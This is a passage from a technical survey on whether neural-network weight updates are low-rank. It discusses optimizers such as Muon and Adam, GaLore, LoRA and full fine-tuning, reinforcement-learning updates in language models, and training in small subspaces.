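The accumulated update has singular values of about 0.121 and 0.021, and the first accounts for 97% of its squared size, so most people would call the update approximately rank one. But the leading singular direction of the new weights is 22.5° away from the first coordinate, where it would be if the 0.05 entries were zero. When singular values start out equal, a small disturbance can rotate the singular directions by a large angle. Orthogonal initialization therefore makes the rotation measure very sensitive, and the disturbance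 from ReLU's kink could be obvious in the rotation plot but look like a low floor in the other.

VGG-16 also began with random uniform weights, whose singular values are spread out. The middle directions of such a matrix have no special relation to the target, so the rotation test of Xu and colleagues has no direct equivalent for VGG-16. The 2K active directions also make up a quarter of the total in a 32-dimensional network with four classes, but with ten classes they would make up only 0.5% (20 directions) in a layer with 4,096 units, the usual width of VGG-16's penultimate layer.

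Real images may also reduce the effect of ReLU's kink. When one input direction dominates, the sign of a hidden unit's input depends almost entirely on the sign of the example's component along that direction. Sonthalia and colleagues proved that, for random weights and a sufficiently dominant direction, ReLU's table of slopes is ½ plus ½ times an outer product of signs. Such a table has rank two, and multiplying it entry by entry with a rank-K matrix gives rank at most 2K. By their estimates, MNIST and the CIFAR-10 features both have a sufficiently dominant direction. Whitening, which Xu and colleagues applied in their comparison, removes any dominant direction. VGG's penultimate layer receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative and so tend to share a large common component, but neither group checked whether this gives the layer's table of slopes a low rank.

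Both findings can therefore be right. Training with ReLU may change the spared directions more than training with a smooth activation does, and the accumulated update may still have a few dominant singular values. Neither group measured both quantities in the same ReLU network.

### Deeper networks and other optimizers

Xu and colleagues went beyond two layers and tested four-layer MLPs with ELU and GELU activations. They predicted the active block of each later layer by passing the first layer's spared directions through the starting weights, as in a linear network. This method isn't guaranteed to work with nonlinear activations between the layers, but the active block again contained almost all of the squared change in each of the first three layers.

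How impressive this is depends on the size of the block, which the paper leaves ambiguous. The main text refers to 64-dimensional data and the appendix to 32-dimensional data. With hidden layers 72 wide, the active block of the second and third layers would hold 5% of the entries for 64-dimensional data and 44% for 32-dimensional data.

They then dropped several assumptions at once, training the networks on unwhitened inputs with cross-entropy loss and batches of 32, using Adam, Muon or gradient descent with momentum. The unwhitened inputs make this a harder test of nonlinearity than the earlier ones, because from the start of training a typical first-layer unit now receives an input between 0.1 and 0.2, where GELU's slope differs from 0.5 by at least about 0.1.

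Most of the change still fell in the active blocks, though the share was lower for Adam and Muon than for momentum. All three optimizers used the same learning rates, 0.0001 for ELU and 0.0005 for GELU, but the same rate can produce very different step sizes in different optimizers. The networks may therefore have been at different stages of learning, so the gap between the optimizers is only a rough indication of their effect on rank.

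### How Muon works against the pattern

Adam rescales each entry separately, which can raise the rank of a step as a side effect. Muon is designed to strengthen the weaker directions. Like momentum, it keeps a running average of past gradients for each weight matrix. If the SVD of that average is USVᵀ, Muon discards the singular values S and steps along UVᵀ, so every direction present in the average gets a step of the same size (*Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, 2026).

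Computing an SVD at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication called Newton–Schulz iterations. The simplest version scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces it:

M → 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM

This step keeps the singular directions unchanged and turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 1 stays at 1, and smaller values move toward it. For example, 0.1 becomes 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.66 over five rounds. Practical versions use steeper polynomials to approach 1 in fewer rounds.

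Muon can change a single step drastically. For example, if a matrix has four singular values equal to 1 and sixty equal to 0.01, the top four account for 99.9% of its squared size. An exact Muon step makes all 64 equal, so the top four then account for 6%.

According to *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026), Muon was originally motivated by an argument from Keller Jordan, who introduced it with colleagues, that ordinary adaptive updates can push hidden-layer matrices toward an undesirable low-rank structure. Muon has at least part of the intended effect on the weights. In the transformers tested in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), weight matrices trained with Muon had more even singular values than those trained with Adam from the start of training, across ten random seeds.

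Surprisingly, most of the change in Xu and colleagues' MLPs still fell in the active blocks, possibly because the weak directions come mostly from small-batch noise. Muon enlarges these directions, but they change every few steps, while the leading directions persist. In the example above, if the four strong directions stayed fixed for 1,000 steps and the other sixty were random at each step, the four would account for more than 98% of the accumulated update's squared size. Momentum of 0.9 would lower this to roughly 80% because it makes successive steps more similar. That is consistent with a weaker but still visible concentration, though Xu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

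If this explanation is right, the pattern under Muon should depend on how much of the weak part of the gradient is noise. On a task with many real but weak components, Muon would amplify those components consistently, and the accumulated update would spread over many directions. The task with four Gaussian clusters has few such components.

*Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) shows the accumulated update more directly, because some of its matrices started at zero, which makes their weights equal to the accumulated update. Under AdamW, a version of Adam with separate weight decay, the rank of these matrices rose slowly and was still rising when training ended. An orthogonalized step, however, is full-rank from the start. An update under AdamW may therefore be low-rank partly because of when training stopped.

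## Are weight updates low-rank in large language models?

Most evidence from large language models suggests that accumulated updates are not low-rank. In pretraining, where a model starts from random weights and learns to predict text, single-step gradients are often close to low-rank. Their sum doesn't have to be, though, and researchers have mostly measured the gradients or the weights rather than the accumulated update. In fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained model to a narrower task, several groups have measured W(t) − W(0) directly, where W(0) is now the pretrained weights. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning spread the update over hundreds or thousands of directions, even on a task where a rank-one update works almost as well.

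### GaLore and low-rank gradients

Much of the interest in gradient rank comes from the cost of memory. Adam stores two running averages for every weight. According to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GaLore*, pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters takes at least 58 GB, of which gradients and Adam's averages fill 42 GB. Their method (short for gradient low-rank projection) saves memory by running Adam in a smaller space:

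1. Every 200 steps, compute the SVD of the current gradient and keep its r leading output directions as the columns of a matrix P.
2. At each step, replace the gradient G with PᵀG, which has only r rows.
3. Run Adam on this smaller matrix.
4. Multiply the result by P to restore the full size, and add it to the weights.

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 128, P and Adam's averages together hold 1.6 million numbers, compared with 34 million for ordinary Adam.

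Zhao and colleagues argue that gradients become low-rank as training proceeds. In a family of networks that includes linear and ReLU networks, the gradient is, up to sign, an average of terms A − BWC, where A, B and C depend on the data and on the other layers. If A, B and C stay constant, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies every independent component of the gradient by its own factor, 1 − ηλ. Components with a large λ soon vanish, and the gradient's stable rank falls until only the slowest-shrinking components remain. But the guaranteed limit on the stable rank can still be high, and in one case they work out it is half the width of the matrix.

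The proof doesn't cover Adam, and A, B and C stay roughly constant only for limited periods. Even where the argument holds exactly, we can infer little from it about the rank of the accumulated update. A component of the gradient vanishes because the network has learned it, but what the network learned remains in the weights.

Suppose a 3 × 3 weight matrix starts at zero and learns to reproduce its input under squared error. The three input coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Only the diagonal weights change. The table shows their values up to time 20, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

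| Input variance | Size of gradient at the start | Size of gradient at time 20 | Weight at time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.86 |

By then the gradient has a stable rank of almost exactly 1, while that of the accumulated update is 2.75.

### How small subspaces fill a large one

GaLore's updates can add up to a full-rank matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 128, the change between two recomputations of P has rank at most 128. After 10,000 steps, the method has used 50 subspaces with a combined 6,400 directions, more than the 4,096 needed for full rank. If none of the subspaces overlapped, 32 would be enough.

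But if every recomputation returned the same P, the total change would stay at rank 128, so its rank depends on how much the subspaces overlap. Zhao and colleagues expected the subspace to change. They describe the total as a sum of changes in successive subspaces, and found that switching subspaces too rarely slowed learning.

*No Subspace to Track* (2026) gives a reason why successive subspaces might differ. In its measurements, a layer's gradient has a small "spike" of well-determined directions, followed by a long tail of singular values with no gap between them. GaLore's usual r is large enough to include many directions from this tail. Because the tail's singular values are so close together, a little noise can change which directions have the largest ones, so each SVD should return roughly the same spike but different tail directions. The total rank would then keep growing.

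The same paper cites earlier work in which random subspaces did as well as those chosen by SVD, because much of the gradient lies outside any core subspace. If that is right, GaLore's success doesn't depend on gradients being low-rank. *Fira* (2024) argues, by contrast, that GaLore performs worse because it loses the information outside its subspace. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists the mechanics of subspace updates among the method's open questions.

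Zhao and colleagues also ran a comparison relevant to the rank of the total update. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the starting weights and trains only a rank-r addition to them, so its accumulated update cannot exceed rank r. GaLore still changes the full weight matrix, a distinction that the survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) emphasizes. The next table gives the perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of language models pretrained on C4, a large collection of web text.

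| Parameters | Layer width | Rank r | Full training | GaLore | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 256 | 128 | 34.06 | 34.88 | 34.99 |
| 130 million | 768 | 256 | 25.08 | 25.36 | 33.92 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 256 | 18.80 | 18.95 | 25.58 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 512 | 15.56 | 15.64 | 19.21 |

In the larger models, capping the rank of the total update worsened results far more than capping the rank of each step. The caps were a quarter to a half of the layer width, so even LoRA's updates here could span many more than a few directions. But rank may not explain the whole gap. ReLoRA, Lialin and colleagues' method of merging successive low-rank updates, has no cap on the total and still reached a perplexity of only 18.33 at 1 billion parameters, though Zhao and colleagues left out its usual warm-up phase of full training. Training through a product of two matrices may work less well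 when the weights start out random.

### Does the gradient's rank fall to one?

In *AdaRankGrad*, Refael, Svirsky and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about gradients. According to their lemma, when networks in GaLore's family are trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the share of the gradient's squared size outside its leading direction shrinks exponentially toward zero.

The lemma needs a further condition. In a one-layer linear network with whitened data, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by 1 − η at every step, so the gradient's rank never changes. Zhao and colleagues' version of the rank-one result includes the condition that the slowest component is unique and is a single outer product.

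The measurements come from fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, a small language model whose layers are 768 wide. At the first step on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task, one direction accounted for 50% of the squared size of an MLP layer's gradient, and two directions accounted for 90%. So that gradient was close to low-rank before the model had learned anything about the task.

Refael and colleagues' training method lowers the rank of its projection whenever fewer directions capture enough of the gradient. On eight language tasks, the rank averaged between 3.65 and 3.91 over a run when the method started at rank 4, and between 5.33 and 7.77 when it started at rank 8. These averages are below the starting ranks but well above one, so there is little sign that the rank soon fell to one.

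In pretraining, the method could discard up to 48% of each gradient's squared size. With 350 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 18.91, compared with 18.80 for full training. With 1 billion, it reached 14.71, compared with 15.56. The full-training figures are the same as in Zhao and colleagues' table, so differences in tuning may explain the apparent advantage at 1 billion. Either way, a model can learn well when nearly half of a gradient's squared size is discarded. This is better evidence of how much of a single gradient is dispensable than of the rank of the sum.

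### Updates and weights under AdamW and Muon

In the AdamW run in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, the accumulated update kept gaining rank until the end, even though the early gradients had unusually low rank. Over the first hundred steps, their effective rank was lower than under any Muon variant that built any structure in the weights. AdamW's accumulated update was the sum of many low-rank steps in different directions.

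Muon needs no such accumulation because it takes an equally large step in every direction of its averaged gradient. *Musec* (2026) tracked the effective rank of single updates in NanoGPT-Medium, a small language model trained on web text, and found it close to the maximum in both the attention and MLP matrices. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.5, although Muon had already become unstable in this model at 0.1, so the results may not reflect stable training. But Muon's design should produce near-full-rank updates at any learning rate.

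How low-rank a pretrained model looks also depends partly on the optimizer. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) compared the query, key and value matrices of a model pretrained with Adam and one pretrained with Muon. Under Muon, all three had a higher stable rank and more even singular values throughout training. This agrees with the comparison in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. Most published spectra come from AdamW models, so they may not describe models pretrained with Muon.

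### Which weight matrices end up low-rank?

In *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues (2024) pretrained LLaMA-130M on C4 for 25,000 steps with Adam and decomposed the published weights of LLaMA-2 7B. They examined both models' weights layer by layer.

The spectra differed by the job of the matrix. The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly tokens attend to each other, came closest to low rank, along with the MLP's gate matrix, which controls how much of each hidden unit passes through. The value matrices and the MLP's up and down matrices did not look low-rank. Position mattered too, and matrices in the first and last layers were closer to low rank than those in the middle. (Jaiswal and colleagues call a spectrum "heavy-tailed" when a few singular values dominate, which is nearly the opposite of the usage described earlier.)

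In most of the 32 query matrices in LLaMA-2 7B, fewer than 400 of the 4,096 normalized singular values were above a cutoff of 0.175. These counts are still much larger than a few. A relative cutoff also makes a matrix seem lower-rank than it is if one singular value is unusually large. Truncating the whole model at this cutoff raised its perplexity from 7 to more than 1,800.

Jaiswal and colleagues attribute the differences to the loss's curvature, as measured by its second derivatives. Their theory predicts that when a few directions have much higher curvature than the rest, the gradient soon settles into those directions. In their experiment, the matrices with the clearest gaps in curvature tended to have the most concentrated weights. The theory assumes plain gradient descent but the experiment used Adam, so the correlation is better evidence than the proof.

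They describe pretrained weights as essentially an accumulation of gradients. With weight decay, this is a fair description of W(t), but the accumulated update, W(t) − W(0), is quite different. Over 500,000 steps with an average learning rate of 0.000165 and a decay strength of 0.1, which are ordinary settings for a 7-billion-parameter model, decay shrinks the starting weights to less than 0.1% of their original size. The accumulated update then contains almost all of −W(0), a random matrix of full rank. So even if a query matrix ends up close to low rank, its accumulated update may not be.

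### LoRA's assumption

Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work, so it is more plausible that a small, simple change could be enough. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds this idea into the model:

W = W(0) + (α/r)BA

The pretrained matrix W(0) stays frozen. B has r columns and starts at zero, A has r rows and starts with random values, and α sets the scale of the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16, training adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

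Aghajanyan and colleagues reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning by adjusting only a small number of parameters. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024), this result led Hu and colleagues to hypothesize that LoRA works because low-rank solutions exist. But even if such a solution exists, unrestricted training may not find it. LoRA's success doesn't show that it will, because LoRA's updates are low-rank by construction.

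In their 2024 paper, Yaras and colleagues removed the restriction. They fine-tuned BERT, another small language model, on STS-B, which involves rating how similar two sentences are. They added a product of three full-width trainable matrices to each of 72 weight matrices, so each update could have any rank. All 72 products ended up with very low rank. Each product's eight leading input directions also lined up with their final positions while the loss was still falling.

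From this, Yaras and colleagues developed Deep LoRA, a compressed version that replaces the three full-width matrices with three small ones between two thin outer matrices. The outer matrices are also trained, but at a lower learning rate. With 256 training examples and a maximum rank of 8, ordinary LoRA used all eight directions in every matrix. Deep LoRA used four or fewer in most matrices, and none in more than half. It also scored higher than LoRA when both were trained on 16, 64 and 256 examples, so LoRA's extra directions did not help on this task.

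These experiments show that very low-rank updates are enough for STS-B. They are weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which changes each weight matrix directly, because the updates here are products of three matrices. Such products tend toward low rank during training, as the growth laws for deep linear networks show. The counting method also makes the rank look lower, because it ignores singular values below 10⁻⁸. If each of the three matrices has a strength of 0.002 in some direction, their product has a strength of 8 × 10⁻⁹ and counts as zero.

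### Full fine-tuning

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on a task of similar difficulty, MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The effective rank of the accumulated updates was consistently above 400. For comparison, a 768 × 768 matrix of independent random entries has an effective rank of about 620.

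They also trained LoRA with r = 768, which imposes no limit on the rank of a 768 × 768 update. Its effective rank stayed below 50 when α was 8 but exceeded 100 when α grew in proportion to r. So the product form and its scaling can lower the effective rank even without a cap. This supports the suspicion that Deep LoRA's low ranks come partly from how it parameterizes the update.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) made the largest of these measurements in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and counted how many directions it took to capture 90% of the update's squared size. At the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, the count was already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks, and it rose as training continued. Counts were higher in MLP matrices than in attention matrices, and higher in the middle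 layers than in the first and last, which roughly matches what Jaiswal and colleagues saw in pretrained weights.

In one query matrix that Biderman and colleagues examined in more detail, about 2,000 of 4,096 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in the weights, both before and after training, and the update's spectrum had a similar shape. A random Gaussian matrix of this size needs about 2,090. By this measure, the update was about as far from low-rank as noise is. Biderman and colleagues also observed that adding a little Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives similar spectra.

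This was continued pretraining on a large new dataset. People most often use LoRA for short instruction tuning, where Biderman and colleagues point out that the update might have lower rank. They also caution that a low-rank solution may exist even though full training didn't find one.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on its own answers or on human preferences between answers, seems to change the weights differently from supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed at all, whereas supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. Yet in the four models whose ranks the paper reports, the update matrices had nearly full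 rank, averaging 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, by contrast, that updates from reinforcement learning are approximately low-rank. The leading direction of these updates made up a larger share of their total size than in supervised fine-tuning or distillation (training on another model's outputs), where the low-rank pattern was absent.

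The two results are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues counted nonzero singular values, while the later paper compared their sizes. A matrix like the halving matrix in the first section has full rank by the first method and is close to rank one by the second.

Rounding may account for part of both the sparsity and the full rank. The models in Mukherjee and colleagues' study store their weights in bfloat16, a format with fewer than three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, and rounding can erase a smaller change when the model is saved. Suppose training adds 0.00002 to every weight of a matrix whose random entries have a standard deviation of 0.02. The true update has rank one, but rounding erases it from the 70% of weights that are larger than about 0.008 in size. The surviving changes follow the random pattern of the small weights,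 so the saved update has full rank, although its leading direction still holds more than a quarter of its squared size.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated differences of up to 10⁻⁵ as zero to allow for numerical error, but this doesn't restore changes that rounding has erased. They attribute the sparsity to training on text close to what the model already produces, so little needs to change. That fits the rounding explanation well, because rounding is more likely to erase smaller changes.

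The leading direction also seems to account for most of the improvement from training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* found that a model with only the rank-one part of the update reasoned about as well as the fully trained one. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), which builds on such results, explains that the test scales the rank-one part up to the norm of the whole update. If the leading direction held a quarter of the squared norm, this would double its strength. The test therefore shows that the direction is useful, but not that the rest of the update could be deleted without this rescaling.

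### Why can a low-rank method match full training?

Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base on MNLI produced a weight update with an effective rank above 400 and reached 87.45% accuracy. Rank-one LoRA reached 86.77%, so most of the full update's rank evidently added little accuracy.

The loss constrains an update only through its effect on the model's answers. MNLI has three possible answers and an STS-B answer is a single number, so only a few directions in each matrix may matter. Full fine-tuning with Adam also changes the weights in other directions. Adam rescales each weight's step, so a weight whose gradient is mostly batch noise can move about as far as one whose gradient has a clear signal, and if the movement doesn't raise the loss, nothing reverses it.

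Random noise can hide a low-rank change. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 update might be the sum of a useful outer product with singular value 1 and random noise of size 0.001 in every entry. The noise makes up 94% of the sum of the squared entries, and capturing 90% of that sum takes about half of the singular directions. But if an input of length 1 points along the useful direction, the outer product changes the layer's output by 1 and the noise changes it by only 0.064. A rank-one method could therefore learn nearly everything useful in this update.

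LoRA also has an advantage over truncating a finished update to rank r. Because it trains both A and B, it can search for the r directions that work best together, which may differ from the leading directions of the unrestricted update.

Comparing GaLore with LoRA suggests that the rank of the total weight update matters more in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on eight language tasks. At rank 4, GaLore averaged 85.89 and LoRA 85.61, and at rank 8 they averaged 85.94 and 85.93. Full fine-tuning averaged 86.28. The two methods scored almost the same at rank 8 even though only GaLore's total update could exceed that rank. In pretraining, the gap between them was large.

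Biderman and colleagues found a similar divide within fine-tuning. The table gives Llama-2-7B's best scores on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems).

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code instructions | HumanEval | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Math instructions | GSM8K | 0.634 | 0.642 |
| 20 billion tokens of code | HumanEval | 0.224 | 0.263 |
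| 20 billion tokens of math text | GSM8K | 0.203 | 0.293 |

The instruction datasets contain about 73 million and 103 million tokens, so LoRA kept up on the small datasets and fell behind on the large ones. It also needed a high rank for code instructions, scoring 0.358 at rank 16 and 0.417 at rank 64 after four passes through the data. So more of the update's directions were useful here than on MNLI, but still far fewer than the thousands needed to reproduce an update like the one from continued pretraining.

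LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same accuracy with different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA adds "intruder dimensions", singular directions that have large singular values and resemble none in the pretrained matrix. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them among the ten leading directions, and in Llama-2-7B trained on math they were also absent from LoRA at rank 2,048. A low-rank method has to concentrate its change in a few directions, so those directions can end up with larger singular values than the pretrained ones.

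Intruder dimensions harm a model's abilities outside the task it was fine-tuned on. In a rank-8 model trained to recognize duplicate questions, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strength of the top intruder dimension in each matrix by 30%. This reduced the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's general language ability by a third, without changing its accuracy on the task.

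## Can the directions that barely move be left out?

Directions that barely move can often be left out, but a plot of singular values can't show whether a particular one can. A direction may barely change because the loss doesn't depend on it, or because the loss depends on it so strongly that each step overshoots and the next one brings the weights back. It may also carry a signal from the starting weights that the rest of the network has come to depend on. Telling these cases apart requires training a network without the direction, or deleting it after training, and then checking the loss.

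### A small copy of a deep linear network

In a deep linear network, we can work out in advance which directions training will leave alone. In their 2024 paper, Yaras and colleagues used this to build a much smaller copy of the network:

1. Draw full-size starting weights at a small scale ε and compute the first layer's gradient once.
2. From this gradient, find the 2r active input directions and follow them through the starting weights to the network's output. Store the input directions as the columns of V and the output directions as the columns of U.
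3. Replace each d × d weight matrix with a 2r × 2r matrix that starts at ε times the identity, and train only these small matrices.

The copy computes UM_L⋯M₁Vᵀ, where M₁ to M_L are the small matrices. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and three layers, it has 300 trainable numbers, compared with 3 million in the full network. U and V add 20,000 fixed numbers. Computing them takes about as much computation as one training step of the full network.

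Each small matrix follows the same path as the active block of the full-size matrix, because gradient descent works the same way in rotated coordinates. The copy therefore omits only the invariant part, in which each of the d − 2r directions passes through the network with strength ρᴸ. The squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the two networks is at most (d − 2r)ε²ᴸ. For ε = 0.001, this is 990 × 10⁻¹⁸, or about 10⁻¹⁵.

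With ε = 1, the difference would start at 990, even though the directions would be just as fixed. The copy matches the full network because the omitted directions contribute almost nothing to the output, which requires small starting weights. In this problem, leaving these directions out never hurts, because the target is zero along them and anything the full network outputs there is error.

The recipe needs an adjustment for matrix completion. Hidden entries distort the first gradient, so the directions it gives can be slightly wrong, and a copy with fixed U and V drifts away from the full network's path. Yaras and colleagues fixed this by also training U and V, at a hundredth of the small matrices' learning rate. On a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 5 with 20% of its entries visible, the copy then ended up on the full network's path. In computing time, it converged about five times faster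 than the full network and about three times faster than a network of similar width that started from random directions.

Kwon and colleagues also shrink the inner layers, but they initialize the outer ones from the data. They set the hidden entries of the target to zero and use the leading singular vectors of the resulting matrix. The narrow network had a lower error than the full one throughout training in a test with a 100 × 100 target of rank 10, 30% of its entries visible and an inner width of 20. They report that their method makes training more than twice as efficient overall.

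They also prove that the narrow network stays ahead when the whole target is visible, assuming that both networks learn the target's components one at a time. But the starting directions in that proof are the target's singular vectors, and anyone who has computed those can already write down the best low-rank answer. The matrix-completion result is more useful evidence because its starting directions are only estimates.

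### Narrow layers in nonlinear networks

Kwon and colleagues then tried the method on one layer each of an MLP and a small ViT. They replaced the penultimate matrix with a product of three matrices, since earlier work had found that extra linear layers can improve accuracy. They then compressed the product to 40 directions.

| Network and data | Version | Test accuracy | Training time | Parameters |
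|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | Original | 89.9% | 83 seconds | 1.85 million |
| | Three linear layers | 90.2% | 96 seconds | 3.08 million |
| | Compressed | 90.3% | 55 seconds | 1.30 million |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | Original | 84.7% | 32.8 minutes | 25.2 million |
| | Three linear layers | 84.9% | 45.8 minutes | 44.1 million |
| | Compressed | 84.9% | 31.4 minutes | 23.8 million |

(Fashion-MNIST is a set of small images of clothing in ten classes. The original caption defines the times as those needed to reach 99% test accuracy, which none of the networks approached, so it may mean training accuracy.)

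The compressed ViT needed only about 145,000 numbers for a layer that originally had 1.6 million, and it lost no accuracy. But it trained only 1.4 minutes faster than the original, which is less than the variation between runs. Only one layer was compressed, and directions are easier to leave out there because the layer comes just before a ten-class output.

Xu and colleagues tested a harder case, an MLP with every hidden layer narrowed. In their low-rank MLP, a matrix V reduces the input to 2K numbers. Small 2K × 2K matrices process these, with the usual activations in between, and a matrix U expands the result to full width before the last activation and the output layer. The initial U and V come from one gradient of the full-size network, much as in the linear case, but both then train at the same rate as the other weights.

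For a three-layer network of width 784 with ten classes, this cuts the number of trained parameters from 1.2 million to 40,000 and the arithmetic per step by a factor of about 30. The setup takes about as much computation as 13 steps of the full network.

On Fashion-MNIST, four-layer low-rank MLPs with GELU and SiLU activations had almost the same test loss and accuracy as the full networks throughout training, which lasted 1,500 passes over the data. When U and V started in random directions, the low-rank MLP got stuck at a much higher loss. Xu and colleagues used plain full-batch gradient descent to match their theory rather than to get the best accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that the low-rank MLP could match a well-tuned full network.

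U and V are trainable, so the low-rank MLP can represent the same functions wherever they start, and the network's size doesn't explain why the random start failed. Xu and colleagues also rotated the starting directions away from the predicted ones by a chosen angle. The result hardly changed up to 45°. At 60° and 75°, training stalled at progressively worse solutions, and at 90° the network never improved on random guessing. A random set of 20 directions in 784 dimensions captures 2.6% of a typical vector's squared length, which corresponds to an angle of about 81°.

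This looks like the slow start of deep networks with small starting weights, where how fast a component grows depends on its current strength. A network that starts far from the active subspace has almost nothing useful to amplify. If that is the cause, larger starting weights or a longer run might make the random start work.

The predicted subspace was less sufficient in a larger network. Xu and colleagues took a VGG-16 whose convolutional layers had already learned from ImageNet, swapped the ReLUs in its three-layer classifier head for GELU or SiLU, and trained it on CIFAR-10. With a low-rank head of width 20, the result depended on whether the convolutional layers could also learn:

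- When the whole network trained, the low-rank head nearly matched the full one, though it took noticeably more passes through the data.
- When the convolutional layers stayed frozen, it trailed by 5 to 10 percentage points. Doubling the width to 40 narrowed the gap considerably, and further doubling helped less, leaving a gap of about 2 to 3 points.

Trainable convolutional layers may adapt their features to the few directions the head can use. If the convolutional layers are frozen, the head has to use whichever directions already carry useful information. If so, the number of directions a layer needs depends on how much the other layers can adapt. Xu and colleagues also estimated the starting directions from a single batch of 128 images, which they suspect explains the slower training.

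### Why random subspaces can work too

Another way to train in few dimensions is to pick random directions in the space of all the network's parameters and allow movement only along those. According to Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Chunyuan Li and colleagues found in 2018 that this reduces performance only slightly if there are enough directions. MNIST and CIFAR-10 require hundreds or a few thousand. Larsen and colleagues also trained networks in random subspaces, in 2022.

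This works because large networks have many solutions. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, which must satisfy ten independent linear conditions to fit the data. The solutions then form a 990-dimensional set, and a random ten-dimensional slice through the starting point will almost certainly contain one. Finding a solution this way shows that solutions are plentiful, but not that ordinary training would have moved in those ten directions. Xu and colleagues also distinguish between the directions in which training is possible and those it takes naturally.

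Training in a random subspace doesn't imply low-rank updates either. A random direction in parameter space changes each weight matrix by a matrix of random numbers, which generally has full rank. Training along just one such direction could therefore give every weight matrix a full-rank update.

### The largest gradients can be the least useful

A third kind of small subspace comes from the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of parameters. Its eigenvectors are directions in the space of all parameters, and each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves along its eigenvector. In a classifier with K classes, about K eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest.

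Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient lies along these K sharpest directions. They trained an MLP on MNIST, and a convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In all three, the share of the gradient's squared length in the ten sharpest directions started small and quickly rose to nearly 1, even though the MLP has about 90,000 directions in total. The subspace spanned by these ten directions changed little after the first hundred or so steps, while the subspace spanned by the next ten kept changing.

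This suggested that training might need only K directions. For a small enough step, the loss falls by the learning rate times the square of the gradient's size, so dropping a tiny part of the gradient should make little difference. Gur-Ari and colleagues noted that this argument assumes the loss is nearly linear over a step.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the idea in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained an MLP, a convolutional network and a transformer on small datasets with stochastic gradient descent until at least 95% of the gradient's length lay in the K sharpest directions. They then continued training with only part of each update, recomputing those directions at each step. The loss stopped falling when they kept only the part in the sharpest directions, but it fell as fast as in ordinary training when they removed that part.

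At that point, the convolutional network had reached only about 53% training accuracy and the transformer about 69%, so the result isn't limited to the end of training.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has only two parameters:

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

This is a narrow valley, with steep walls in the x direction and a gentle slope toward zero along y. Each step of stochastic gradient descent here uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy at random, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Without this noise, x would settle at zero, but the noise keeps pushing it away, typically by about 2.3% of y.

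The gradient along x is then about 23 times as large as the gradient along y, so x accounts for 99.8% of the gradient's squared size. Yet steps along x alone don't change y, so the ½y² part of the loss never falls. The steps along x also mostly cancel each other out. When Song and colleagues allowed only steps along the sharpest directions in the real networks, the weights also stayed close to where they started. A direction can therefore dominate the gradient at every step but contribute little to the accumulated update.

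Switching to full-batch gradient descent with a low learning rate removed the noise. The gradient then quickly stopped aligning with the sharpest directions, although the weights followed nearly the same path. At high learning rates, the gradient aligned with these directions even without noise, because the steps bounce between the valley's walls. Restricting the updates to these directions again stopped progress.

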